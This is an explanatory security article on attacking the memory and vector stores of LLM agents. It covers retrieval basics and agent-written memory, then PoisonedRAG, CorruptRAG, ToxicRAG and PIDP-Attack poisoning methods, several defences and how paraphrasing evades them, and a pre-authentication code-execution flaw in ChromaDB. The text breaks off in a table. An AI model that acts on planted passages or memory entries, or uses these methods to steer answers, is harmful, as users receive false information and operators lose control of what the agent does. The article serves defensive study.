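# Attack paths through the memory and vector stores of LLM agents

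## What an agent stores, who writes it and how it is read back

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text. An LLM agent combines such a model with ordinary software that gives it a task, carries out the tool calls it writes (search the web, open a file, send an email), adds the results to the text and runs the model again until the task ends. The text for each round must fit in the model's context window, the limited amount it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). This text typically includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far and the output of the tools. All of it disappears when the session ends unless something copies it elsewhere.

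Agents read from stores when they need information from a company's documents or need to remember what a user told them in an earlier session. A store is any data outside the model's weights (the numbers set during training) that persists between sessions and that the agent reads. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) says that memory turns a stateless tool into a collaborator that learns, but also enlarges the attack surface. An attacker who can get text into a store can steer the agent in a later session, and one who can read the store without permission can learn what it holds. The write path is the steps by which content from a source, such as a web page or an email, ends up in a store.

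### From a document to the prompt

A knowledge base, a collection of documents prepared for an agent to search, is the easiest store to understand. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches stored text relevant to a request and adds it to the model's prompt before the model answers. For example, a company might load its IT handbook into a RAG system.

The software begins by cutting the handbook into chunks, because a whole manual would crowd the context window. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* reference gives a default of at most 800 tokens per chunk, with neighbouring chunks sharing 400. A 2,000-token page then becomes four chunks, which begin at tokens 0, 400, 800 and 1,200, and everything except the first and last 400 tokens of the page sits in two of them. (Anyone who later wants to remove a sentence has to find both copies.)

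An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. OpenAI's file search tool uses 256 numbers per chunk by default, according to its documentation. The system stores the embeddings in a vector index, a data structure that finds the ones nearest to a query's embedding, and keeps the text of each chunk alongside.

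When a user asks a question, the same embedding model converts the question, and the index looks up the closest chunks. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's embedding and d is a chunk's embedding. The dot product q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Doubling every number in a vector leaves the score unchanged because it depends only on direction.

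In an example with embeddings of three numbers instead of 256, the question "How do I reset my VPN password?" has the embedding (2, 1, 0), whose length is √5, about 2.236.

| Chunk | Embedding d | q · d | ‖d‖ | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resetting VPN access | (4, 3, 0) | 11 | 5 | 0.98 |
| Rules for choosing passwords | (1, 2, 2) | 4 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Booking a meeting room | (0, 3, 4) | 3 | 5 | 0.27 |

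Top-k retrieval returns the k stored items that score highest against the query. With k = 2, the VPN chunk and the password rules go into the prompt and the meeting-room chunk is left out. If someone adds a fourth chunk with the embedding (6, 3, 1), it scores 0.99, ranks first and displaces the password rules. The formula doesn't account for who wrote the text or whether it is true. Since only the ranking matters, a planted passage just has to outscore the genuine passages on the questions the attacker cares about, even if its own score is low.

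Production systems add steps to this basic process. OpenAI's file search tool rewrites the query, runs a keyword search alongside the semantic one, reranks the results and adds at most 20 chunks to the context, or up to 16,000 tokens of stored text at the default chunk size. According to OpenAI's retrieval guide, a direct search of a vector store also returns each result's similarity score and source file. The file name helps an investigator somewhat, but it does not identify who wrote a given sentence in the file.

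Attackers can act at several points along this route. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attack papers by where the attacker first intervenes. In 42, the attacker plants content before any retrieval. Another 16 extract private content from the store, five tamper with the query, the ranking or the retriever, and one works through retrieved text once it is in the prompt. Of 56 defence papers, only four mainly protect the knowledge base itself. Experts picked the sample from 552 eligible works, so the counts are a rough guide, but selection is unlikely to explain such a large gap between attack and defence research.

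### Memory that the agent writes

Somebody at the company decided to load the handbook. Long-term memory, which is what an agent keeps from earlier sessions, usually grows without any such decision, because the agent does the writing. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, define an agent's memory system as a triple:

M = (S, W, R)

S is the persistent store. The write function W: C → S takes the context C and produces an update to the store. The retrieval function R: Q → P(E) takes a query from the set Q and returns a subset of the stored entries E, where P(E) is the set of all subsets of E.

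The security problem is that W takes the context as input, and the context includes any web page the agent has opened. Someone who can get text into the context therefore supplies part of W's input without access to S. R's output then enters the context of a later session, where it can become input to W again.

Agents differ considerably in how they write and read memory. A write can be direct, when a command specifies what to save, or inferred, when the model selects what to save. Dash and colleagues divide these writes into four channels, one of which is compaction, the replacement of a long interaction history with a shorter summary when the context window fills or a session ends. They also compare how two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw, read memory. HERMES copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a stored sentence is in the model's context whether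 or not it is relevant to the task. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool, so text planted there by an attacker reaches the model only if a later search retrieves it.

S can hold facts, records of past tasks and procedures. A fact describes the user or the surroundings, such as a preferred airport or a refund policy. A task record describes what the agent did and how it turned out, so that the agent can repeat a success or avoid a failure. A procedure, which developers often call a skill, is a set of steps that the agent loads and follows when a new task matches it. Dash and colleagues rate procedures as the higher-impact target because a false fact only informs the model's reasoning, while a procedure directs what the model does.

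Terminology for agent memory has not settled. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), one of the main surveys, groups task records and procedures as "experiential" memory, separate from factual memory and working memory (the scratchpad for the current task, held in the context window). Another common scheme has working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory, where semantic memory corresponds to facts and episodic memory roughly to task records. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) traces this scheme to cognitive psychology through the CoALA framework.

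An item's history matters more than its form to an attacker or an auditor. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a fact and a skill can both be plain text, but the agent may have compiled the skill from several earlier runs. Such a skill is a derived record, which is a summary, graph edge, embedding or skill computed from earlier content. If one of those runs was bad, finding it doesn't repair the skill.

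### Why stored text can act as an instruction

An LLM processes the system prompt, the user's request, the retrieved chunks and the tool output as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for data. Databases were once open to a similar attack. An attacker could type a database command into a web form and the server would execute it, until programmers learned to pass user input through a separate channel that the server treats only as data. Developers can label untrusted text and train a model to respect the labels, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and respecting them is a learned tendency. Dash and colleagues add that once several sources share a context window, the model cannot reliably identify which source a claim came from.

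The researchers' own benchmark gives some idea of how well labels work. In part of it, they marked the planted text as external data and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. Averaged over all attack types, with labelled and unlabelled cases pooled, planted content reached memory about a third of the time on OpenClaw and two thirds of the time on HERMES.

Saving text to memory removes the little context that showed where it came from. While a web page is in the context window, the surrounding tool output identifies it as a web page. If the agent saves a sentence from that page, the sentence can come back weeks later as part of the agent's own memory, and current systems have no robust way to track its source.

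A planted sentence need not look like an instruction. A document might describe re-entering credentials at a certain address as normal procedure for staff on a network. An agent can save that as network policy and act on it later, and a filter that searches incoming text for commands would find none. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors without retraining them. PromptArmor, the most accurate overall, caught 84% of the planted texts that carried explicit markers and 42.5% of those that did not.

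Ordinary prompt injection is text that the model reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It works only while the text is in the context window, so an attacker who wants the same effect later has to get the text in front of the agent again. Poisoning puts false or harmful content into a store so that the agent later retrieves and uses it, and one successful write may be enough. The two overlap, since an injected instruction often causes the write. But by the time the agent uses a poisoned entry, the page it came from may be gone, and as Lin and colleagues observe, a detector that examines one turn at a time never covers both the write and the later use. Damage can also build up through many slightly biased entries, none of which a filter would catch, or spread to other agents that share the store.

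The security foundation OWASP lists memory poisoning as entry ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning", in its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which characterises it by changes in behaviour long after the initial interaction. A co-lead of that entry gives an example in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026). If a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cloned a repository and approved the installation of its dependencies, planted text could enter persistent memory and then influence sessions in other projects and after reboots. Anthropic has since narrowed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt.

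### The stores and their writers

Six kinds of store recur in the attack literature. The table lists the people and programs that normally write to each.

| Store | Who can normally write to it | How the agent reads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document collection | Staff who load files; indirectly, anyone whose web page, email or support ticket the loading software picks up | Top-k retrieval over chunks, often with a keyword search |
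| Vector database | The loading software, and anyone else with credentials for the database server | A nearest-neighbour query against the vector index |
| Saved facts | The user, through ordinary conversation; the model, when it judges something worth keeping | Copied into the prompt at the start of a session, or fetched by a search |
| Notes and skill files | The agent; any person or program with access to its files | Notes at the start of a session or through a search tool; a skill when a task matches it |
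| Task records | The agent, after a task; where users share the store, in effect every user whose requests the agent records | A search for similar past tasks, which then serve as worked examples |
| Graph | Software that extracts entities and relations from conversations or documents | A search for a relevant entity, then the relations around it |

The document collection and the vector database often hold the same content, once as files and once as chunks with embeddings. They have separate rows because one can be secure while the other is not. For example, restricting who may edit the handbook does not protect the database if its server accepts writes from anyone who can reach it.

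Someone without permission to write to an agent's memory can still influence what gets written there. MITRE's *Memory* entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, makes this point about saved facts, which sit in a database specific to one user. The user controls that database by talking to the model, so an instruction hidden in a document the model reads can make the model write to it too, even though whoever wrote the document has no account on the system.

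### Access control, provenance and update

Running one of these stores raises three engineering questions. Access control covers who may write to the store and who may read which items. Provenance covers where an item came from and what the system has since derived from it. Update covers how an operator corrects an item, deletes it or restores an earlier state. In a survey posted in April 2026 and expanded that November, Lin and colleagues turn these questions into five requirements, each with a formal definition and a proposed test.

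Two of them concern access. Write authorization means that every entry has an authenticated source, and that this source had permission to make that particular write under the policy in force at the time. A flag by which the system reports its own approval does not count. Principal-scoped retrieval limits what a search may return. A principal is a person, agent or service on whose behalf the system reads or writes something, and each entry m carries a set, scope(m), of the principals who may currently see it. For every query q and principal π, the search must satisfy

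R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

where M is now the set of entries in memory. In words, nobody gets back an entry outside their current permissions. The rule governs entries as they leave the store, so a summary that blends several people's entries needs a check of its own before release. That matters most where several tenants (customers or groups that share one system) have their data in the same index.

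Provenance visibility means an authorized auditor can trace any entry back through every summary and merge to the event that first wrote it.

For updates, rollback means that an operator can restore memory to an earlier recovery point, provided the restored version respects every deletion and withdrawn permission since then. Otherwise, an operator who restored Tuesday's snapshot to remove a poisoned entry would also bring back the medical note that a user deleted on Wednesday. Verified forgetting measures how likely deleted content is to be exposed, because traces of it may survive in summaries and indexes. A tester draws probing questions from a declared distribution and runs them through declared channels. The probability that a probe exposes the deleted content must not exceed a threshold ε that the tester fixed in advance. The result holds only for those probes and channels.

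An agent with no memory would trivially pass several of these tests, so Lin and colleagues add a usefulness condition. On a workload that depends on memory, the agent must reach a minimum score that is higher than what it achieves with its memory switched off. A store that meets the requirements can still hold false entries, even fully traceable ones, because an authorized source can be wrong. No store can prevent this by itself, so the value must be checked as well as its source before an agent acts on it.

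Seven of the survey's eight authors list an affiliation with MemTensor, a Shanghai company that builds memory systems. The survey's appendix compares two systems, MemOS and Mem0, against the requirements and lists more of the necessary features for MemOS. That comparison relies on what each system's developers wrote about it, and MemOS shares authors with the survey, an overlap that is disclosed in the survey. The requirements themselves are easier to trust because an outsider could run the tests on any product.

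### What a "success rate" measures

An attack that writes to memory works only if the system stores the planted item and the item then changes the agent's behaviour. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the system stores the item. The use rate is the share of those stored items that change the agent's behaviour. The end-to-end rate is the share of all attempts in which both happen, and it equals the write rate times the use rate.

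Papers use "attack success rate" for the write rate, the use rate and the end-to-end rate. Dash and colleagues use it for the write rate and call the use rate "retrieval success rate". The choice of rate can reverse a reader's impression of an attack. On OpenClaw, planted text that triggers a save only after the user gives a common reply such as "yes" had a write rate of 67.89%, almost four times the 18.25% for text that simply commands the agent to remember something. But the conditional text had a use rate of 13.79%, against 44.23% for the plain command. Multiplying the two rates gives end-to-end rates of about 9% for the conditional text and 8% for the plain command.

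Other papers define success rates differently. For InjecMEM, an attack that plants an entry through a single interaction, Lin and colleagues report a success rate of 76.6% when the agent retrieves the entry and 35.6% for retrieval and success together. For ADAM, which extracts private records from memory, an attempt succeeds if it recovers at least one record the attacker had not seen before, so the success rate does not measure how much of the database leaked.

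Studies of document collections often start with the planted passage already in the store. Their headline number is then a use rate, which doesn't account for how hard it is to plant the passage. The end-to-end rate in a real deployment depends on that difficulty too. Even a low end-to-end rate offers little reassurance if the attacker can keep trying. At 9% per attempt, ten independent attempts would have a better than 60% chance of at least one success, though real attempts against the same agent are unlikely to be fully independent.

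## A document collection with planted passages: PoisonedRAG and its successors

How hard it is to plant a passage depends on how the operator fills the knowledge base. Staff may upload files one at a time, as with the IT handbook, but software often does much of the loading. A crawler revisits a list of websites, or a connector copies whatever appears in a shared folder, a wiki or a support queue. Anyone who can write to one of these sources, for example by editing the wiki or opening a support ticket, can therefore add text to the knowledge base.

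*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to plant passages in a document collection. An attacker can edit Wikipedia pages that the collection copies, publish a fake news story or website for a crawler to find, or work inside the company that runs the collection. The paper cites a conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. If an operator copies a page before such an edit is reverted, the edit stays in the collection at least until the next reload.

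PoisonedRAG was the first attack to show that a few planted texts can determine a RAG system's answers, and researchers evaluate later attacks and defences against it.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

The attacker in PoisonedRAG picks a target question Q, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a false target answer R, such as "Tim Cook". They can add N texts per question to the collection, but they can't read the collection or query the model that writes the answers. In the black-box setting, they know nothing about the retriever (the embedding model and search that select the passages). In the white-box setting, they have the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a published embedding model.

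A planted passage P must meet two conditions. Let D be the clean collection, Γ the set of planted passages and E(Q; D ∪ Γ) the top-k passages for Q once both are in the store.

- Retrieval condition: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ). The passage must rank among the top k.
- Generation condition: LLM(Q; {P}) = R. The model must give the target answer when P is the only passage it sees.

These conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question ranks very high but contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted such texts, the retriever returned them every time, but only 3% of the answers on one dataset matched the target. A text with only the false claim steers the model well but is retrieved less often. On the same dataset, such texts filled fewer than half of the top five places, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions.

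PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means that one follows the other. The attacker makes I first, by asking a language model for about 30 words of prose from which the target answer follows. They then give the model that text and the question to check that it produces the target answer, and try again if it doesn't. This took between one and three attempts on average.

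S gets the passage retrieved. In the black-box setting S is simply the question, copied word for word, because nothing resembles a question more than the question itself. With white-box access, the attacker can search for something better:

S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

Here f_Q and f_T are the functions that embed questions and texts, and Sim is the similarity score. The search starts from the question and swaps tokens to raise the score, which tends to turn S into gibberish. This optimization brought little benefit. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the optimized passages succeeded on 97%, 94% and 90% of questions in the three datasets, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for passages that just copied the question.

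The finished black-box passage reads like a question followed by a short encyclopedia entry. It contains no command for a filter to find.

### What five passages achieved

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public question-answering datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and HotpotQA's questions often require facts from more than one passage. MS-MARCO consists of passages from the web. The researchers planted five passages per question and had the retriever return five. The table gives black-box success rates, which are the shares of target questions for which the system produced the false answer.

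| Dataset | Clean texts | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Lowest of eight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% | 88% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% | 89% |

These figures are use rates, and they may be a little high because the scoring counted any answer that contained the target string, including one in which GPT-4 attributed the false claim to an "alternate universe". When the researchers checked GPT-4's answers on NQ by hand, the rate fell from 97% to 92%.

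The size of the collection offers almost no protection, since a planted passage only has to outrank the few clean passages closest to the question. The attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time against a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The attack is also hard to notice by accident, because planted passages rarely turn up for other questions. Of 1,000 other questions put to the poisoned NQ system, 0.3% retrieved a planted passage and none got a different answer because of it.

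The attack was less effective against an agent that decides for itself what to search for and when to stop, succeeding on 72% of questions from NQ, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO. One likely reason is that such an agent writes its own search queries, so a passage that opens with the user's exact question loses some of its advantage. These lower figures are probably more relevant to anyone running agents.

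### Five places in the prompt

If the retriever returns k = 5 passages and the clean collection has two that give the right answer, the other three would normally be loosely related text.

An attacker who plants five PoisonedRAG passages can fill all five retrieval places, pushing the two genuine passages to sixth and seventh, so the model never receives them. The experiments came close to this, with planted passages filling 96% of the places on NQ (4.8 out of five on average) and essentially all of them on HotpotQA.

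An attacker who plants one passage gets one place at most. The model now reads one false passage, two correct ones and two that don't settle the matter. Zou and colleagues measured how often the black-box attack succeeds for each number of planted passages among the five:

| Planted passages among the five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
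| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One false passage among five leads the model to the false answer about half the time, though it would rarely do so if the model took a simple vote over the passages. This is partly because the other four are seldom all relevant to the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had a model judge the relevance of the top five clean passages for each of 50 NQ questions. For most of the questions, it judged fewer than three to be relevant.

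PoisonedRAG succeeds less often when the context contains enough correct passages to outweigh the planted ones. When Zhang and colleagues planted one PoisonedRAG passage per question, the attack succeeded on 69% of NQ questions with GPT-4o-mini, but on 14% after they added more correct text to the context. Retrieving more passages helps less. With five planted passages and 50 retrieved, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

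Zhang and colleagues designed their own attack, CorruptRAG, to work even when correct passages outnumber the planted one. Its single passage also opens with the question, but then it mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest finding. Two correct passages that would count as evidence against PoisonedRAG's false answer therefore match CorruptRAG's description of outdated texts, and so would a third or fourth. With the added correct text, CorruptRAG's success rate on NQ fell only from 97% to 80%.

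CorruptRAG has two versions. CorruptRAG-AS fills in a fixed template, which makes its effect narrow. If the passage gives a false answer to "What century do we live in?", a related yes-or-no question still gets the right answer. CorruptRAG-AK has a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose so that the false claim can carry over to related questions. Both require the attacker to know the correct answer, which is a small obstacle if they can ask the system the question.

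Zhang and colleagues describe PoisonedRAG as effective only when the planted passages outnumber the correct ones. Their results don't really support this, since a single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded on 52% to 83% of questions across their four models and three datasets. Planting five passages is also not always much harder than planting one. For example, someone with an account on a company wiki can create five pages about as easily as one, although five give a reviewer more to find.

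### A false update and an altered query

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), posted in September, also uses one passage per question. Its passage invents a reason to reject the right answer, whereas CorruptRAG's asserts that the answer is outdated. In one example, a passage about a 1995 film acknowledges the actor whom earlier cast lists credited with a role, then claims that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected the record and that several film archives now credit someone else. The attacker's model checks whether the passage produces the target answer and, if not, revises it up to twice.

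Success rates on four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) ranged from 61% to 91%. Lu and colleagues reran the older attacks with one passage each and got 22% to 46% for PoisonedRAG and 28% to 77% for the two versions of CorruptRAG, well below what Zhang and colleagues had reported. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Lu and colleagues used different models and a different retriever, and had a language model judge whether each answer adopted the false claim.

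ToxicRAG's lead over other attacks is less certain than its overall effectiveness. On NQ with Llama 3 8B, it scored 88%, five points ahead of the next-best attack, the single-passage method AuthChain. But in a separate run in the same paper, with the same model, retriever and settings, it scored 71%. That 17-point difference is larger than any lead the paper reports. The collections were also small, with 115 to 127 clean passages for NQ, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO, though ToxicRAG's score did not collapse in a HotpotQA test with up to 100,000 passages.

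Most of ToxicRAG's failures on MS-MARCO happened at retrieval. For about a third of the questions, no planted passage reached the top five. ToxicRAG's passages don't open with a copy of the question, so they lose some of the ranking advantage that PoisonedRAG's passages have.

PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG all require the attacker to guess what somebody will ask. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) removes that requirement by also altering the queries. The attacker plants passages, five by default, about one question of their choice. They also append a short text to every query in transit, for example through a compromised browser plugin or a proxy server. This text contains the attacker's question, which moves the query's embedding closer to the planted passages, and an instruction to answer that question instead, so the system gives the attacker's answer whatever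 the user asked.

The table shows results on the newest models in each set of experiments.

| Attack | Planted passages | Model | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 93% | 77% | Wang and colleagues |
| PoisonedRAG | 1 | GPT-4o | 52% | 67% | 61% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PoisonedRAG | 1 | Qwen3-4B | 46% | 46% | 43% | Lu and colleagues |
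| CorruptRAG-AK | 1 | GPT-4o | 85% | 89% | 88% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 1 | Qwen3-4B | 77% | 57% | 59% | Lu and colleagues |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | Qwen3-4B | 91% | 78% | 62% | Lu and colleagues |
| PIDP-Attack | 5, plus text added to the query | gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 89% | Wang and colleagues |
| PIDP-Attack | 5, plus text added to the query | Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 100% | 99% | Wang and colleagues |

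All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for the strongest current models could be quite different.

PIDP-Attack's near-perfect scores should be discounted somewhat, because Wang and colleagues used only one target question and one false answer for each of three datasets, while PoisonedRAG had to succeed on a different target for each question. PIDP-Attack also requires much more access than PoisonedRAG. An attacker who controls a proxy between the user and the system may be able to change the answers directly, without planting any passages. The attack makes most sense where the attacker can alter queries but not responses, for instance through a service that only rewrites queries.

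The attack fails when the planted passages don't reach the prompt. On MS-MARCO, it succeeded only about 30% of the time with one planted passage, compared with more than 90% with five. Success also drops when more retrieved passages dilute the planted ones. With Qwen2.5-7B on MS-MARCO, it fell from 97% at k = 5 to 82% at k = 10. Some models with strong safety training refused to follow the added instruction, which brought the success rate close to zero. Wang and colleagues note that operators could reduce the risk by stripping unusual text from the ends of queries.

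### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to prevent one passage from overriding the others. It has the model answer the question from each retrieved passage alone, then aggregates the answers. The keyword version collects keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that recur often enough and builds the final answer from them.

In the example with k = 5 and one CorruptRAG passage, the model gives the false answer once and the correct answer twice. The planted passage can still call the correct answer outdated, but isolation removes the advantage this gave CorruptRAG over PoisonedRAG, because the model reads the genuine passages separately and the claim doesn't affect the answers it draws from them.

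RobustRAG also provides a certificate, a mathematical guarantee for a given question that holds as long as no more than a fixed number of the retrieved passages are corrupt. Within that limit, the guarantee holds whatever the corrupt passages say, so an attacker can't defeat it by rewording them. But it doesn't limit how many planted passages the retriever returns. If an attacker fills all five places, all five separate answers are false and the guarantee no longer applies.

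Reading passages separately and looking for repeated answers makes the system less useful. A HotpotQA question may need facts from two passages, which the model then can't combine. Even for simpler questions, the correct answer may appear in only one passage and so not be repeated.

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested a simplified version of RobustRAG on 30 questions per dataset, with five planted passages and k = 50. At its best setting, the system answered 36.7% of NQ questions and 66.7% of HotpotQA questions correctly, while PoisonedRAG succeeded on 6.7% and 3.3%, respectively. The system needed 31 to 36 model calls per question. A stricter rule for keeping keywords lowered accuracy without stopping more attacks. These figures give only a rough idea of the trade-off because the test used few questions and a cruder method of extracting keywords than the original RobustRAG.

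### Filtering passages before the model reads them

TRIS, Bin Munir and colleagues' own defence, sits between the retriever and the model and removes suspicious passages. It has three filters:

- The clustering filter converts the retrieved passages into embeddings with a different embedding model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. When 50 passages come back and five are planted, the planted ones often fall outside it.
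- The overlap filter compares the start of each passage with the question and drops the passage if they are nearly identical. It targets PoisonedRAG's habit of copying the question.
- The consistency filter asks a language model to answer the question from its own knowledge, then drops passages that strongly contradict that answer without evidence of a legitimate update.

With only the clustering and overlap filters on, TRIS cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on NQ, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. The overlap filter accounts for most of the reduction and, when used alone, lowered the NQ rate to 4%.

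An attacker who knows about the overlap filter can paraphrase the question at the start of the passage instead of copying it. When Bin Munir and colleagues tested this, an average of 4.97 of the five planted passages still reached the top 50 on NQ. With the clustering and overlap filters on, the attack succeeded on 32% of NQ questions and 44% of HotpotQA questions. Adding the consistency filter lowered the NQ rate to 15% but took an extra 16 to 19 seconds per question. The researchers did not test an attacker who also knows which embedding model does the clustering, or one who knows all the thresholds.

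TRIS needs a fairly long list of passages. At k = 5, the clustering became unreliable and the attack succeeded on 85% to 93% of questions, compared with 3% to 4% from k = 10 upwards. An operator who adds TRIS to a system with a small k would therefore get very little protection.

The tests covered only passages of the PoisonedRAG type. A CorruptRAG passage starts with the question, so the overlap filter should catch it unless the attacker paraphrases the question. ToxicRAG looks harder to catch because its passages don't start with the question and consist of fabricated evidence for an update, which the consistency filter accepts as a reason to keep a contradictory passage. Lu and colleagues left defences to future work, so these experiments don't test ToxicRAG against TRIS.

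The consistency filter also depends on the model already knowing the answer. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the filter abstained every time and kept every passage. The other filters removed the planted passages, but those passages weren't written to evade those filters. A general-purpose model also has no prior knowledge of a company's refund policy or VPN address, so the same limitation applies to questions about them.

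The mismatch between ToxicRAG and TRIS is part of a wider pattern. Xu and colleagues observe that planted text is becoming more fluent and better suited to the collection around it, while defences that act after retrieval often assume it will look unusual. They also find that 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey target future questions or records that the attacker hasn't fixed in advance, as PIDP-Attack does. Only two of the 56 defence papers address such attacks.

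### Tracing a bad answer to its source

After a user or monitoring system questions an answer, RAGForensics uses a language model to find the passages in the collection that support it, so that the operator can remove them. Because the search starts from a specific answer, nobody has to guess what an attacker might want, but the method can't help with false answers that go unquestioned.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reimplemented RAGForensics to compare it with their own detector, TRACE, in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. In tests with three small models, the reimplementation detected 85% to 99% of standard PoisonedRAG attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. The passages were not designed to evade RAGForensics, so these figures don't measure how well it would detect an attacker who adapts to it.

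TRACE does not require a suspect answer. It finds the words in each retrieved passage that most influence the model's output and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several passages. It detected 95% to 100% of the attacks in the same comparison, usually in about a second. But the setting behind those figures requires a word to recur in at least three passages, and a CorruptRAG or ToxicRAG attacker plants only one passage. True agreement between passages can also trigger an alarm. At a more balanced setting, this happened in 39% of tests on clean passages that all supported the correct answer. TRACE may therefore be useful against an attacker who plants many passages, but it is poorly suited to the newer attacks.

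### Adding, tracing and removing documents

All of these defences start from passages already in the store. An operator has more control earlier, when deciding who may add a document. The operator can check who is able to edit each source, which may be anyone for a crawled website or a public support queue. Text from open sources can still be useful, but the operator can keep it in a separate collection and exclude it when answering questions about payments, passwords or medical advice. For a wiki, the operator can hold new edits for review before the loader picks them up, which also helps keep out edits that other users would have reverted the next day.

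If each chunk keeps a record of its source, a system can count independent sources instead of passages, so that five passages planted from one account count as one source rather than five. It can also rank passages by how far the operator trusts their source. A file name is enough for a handbook with one owner, but a wiki page with forty editors also needs the version and the editor, and a ticket needs the customer's account.

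To find a bad document, an investigator needs to know which chunks the model was given when it produced the bad answer. Asking the question again may not retrieve the same chunks, because the collection may have changed. With PIDP-Attack, the user's original question may not retrieve the planted passages either, because the attack relies on text added to the question to retrieve them. The system therefore has to log the query as the retriever received it and the chunks the retriever returned.

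The operator has to remove every chunk that contains the planted text and every record derived from it, such as a graph of entities and relations. The operator also has to correct or block the original page, or the next crawl will bring the planted text back. If the chunks carry an author and a loading date, the next step is to search for other documents from the same account, since an attacker who planted one passage for one question may well have planted others for questions that nobody has asked yet.

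## The vector database server and the vectors on its disk: the ChromaDB flaw of 2026

The loading software passes its chunks to a vector database, usually a server that other programs reach over a network. Anyone who takes over that server can copy all the stored text and change it without touching the wiki or the support queue.

Control of the database also makes poisoning easier. A wiki editor can influence a passage's embedding only through its wording, but someone who controls the database can store any text with any embedding. In the VPN example, they could give a passage on any subject the same embedding as the question, (2, 1, 0). Its cosine with the question would be 1, so it would rank first, and a filter that compares the wording of the passage and the question wouldn't flag it. An operator could catch the mismatch by recomputing embeddings from the stored text, but an ordinary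 search doesn't recompute them.

Vector databases can have the same flaws as any other server software. In May 2026 the AI security company HiddenLayer disclosed one in ChromaDB, an open-source vector database with about 13 million downloads a month. Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, showed that an attacker without an account could run any program on the server. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-45829, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

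### A model loaded before the credentials check

ChromaDB groups its records into collections. Each collection has an embedding function, a setting that determines which model converts its text into vectors. The client (the program that sends requests to the server) can choose this model when it creates the collection. This is useful because one model may handle technical manuals better and another may handle several languages.

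In the vulnerable version, the server deals with such a request in this order:

1. It reads the name of the embedding model and the loading options that the client sent.
2. It downloads that model from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can publish models, and loads it.
3. It checks the client's credentials and refuses the request if they are missing or wrong.

Loading a model can run code, because some models need custom Python files to work. Hugging Face's software has an option, `trust_remote_code`, that makes it run whatever files come with the model. ChromaDB let the client switch this option on. The server checked only that each loading option had a simple type, such as a number or a true/false value, so it accepted "true". An attacker could therefore publish a "model" containing their own program and ask the server to load it. The server would run the program in step 2, before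 rejecting the request in step 3.

Lammerts (2026) reproduced the attack in *CVE-2026-45829* the day after HiddenLayer published it. The test server required a secret token and refused an ordinary request without one. A second request, also without a token, named a model that carried test code, and the code ran inside the server process. The fake model had no weights, so loading crashed before the server checked credentials. The server replied with an error about missing model files, so a successful attack looks like a failed request in its log.

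### Why the attack needed two mistakes

The server let the client choose what code to run, and ran it before authenticating the client. The table shows what each combination would allow.

| | Credentials checked first | Model loaded first |
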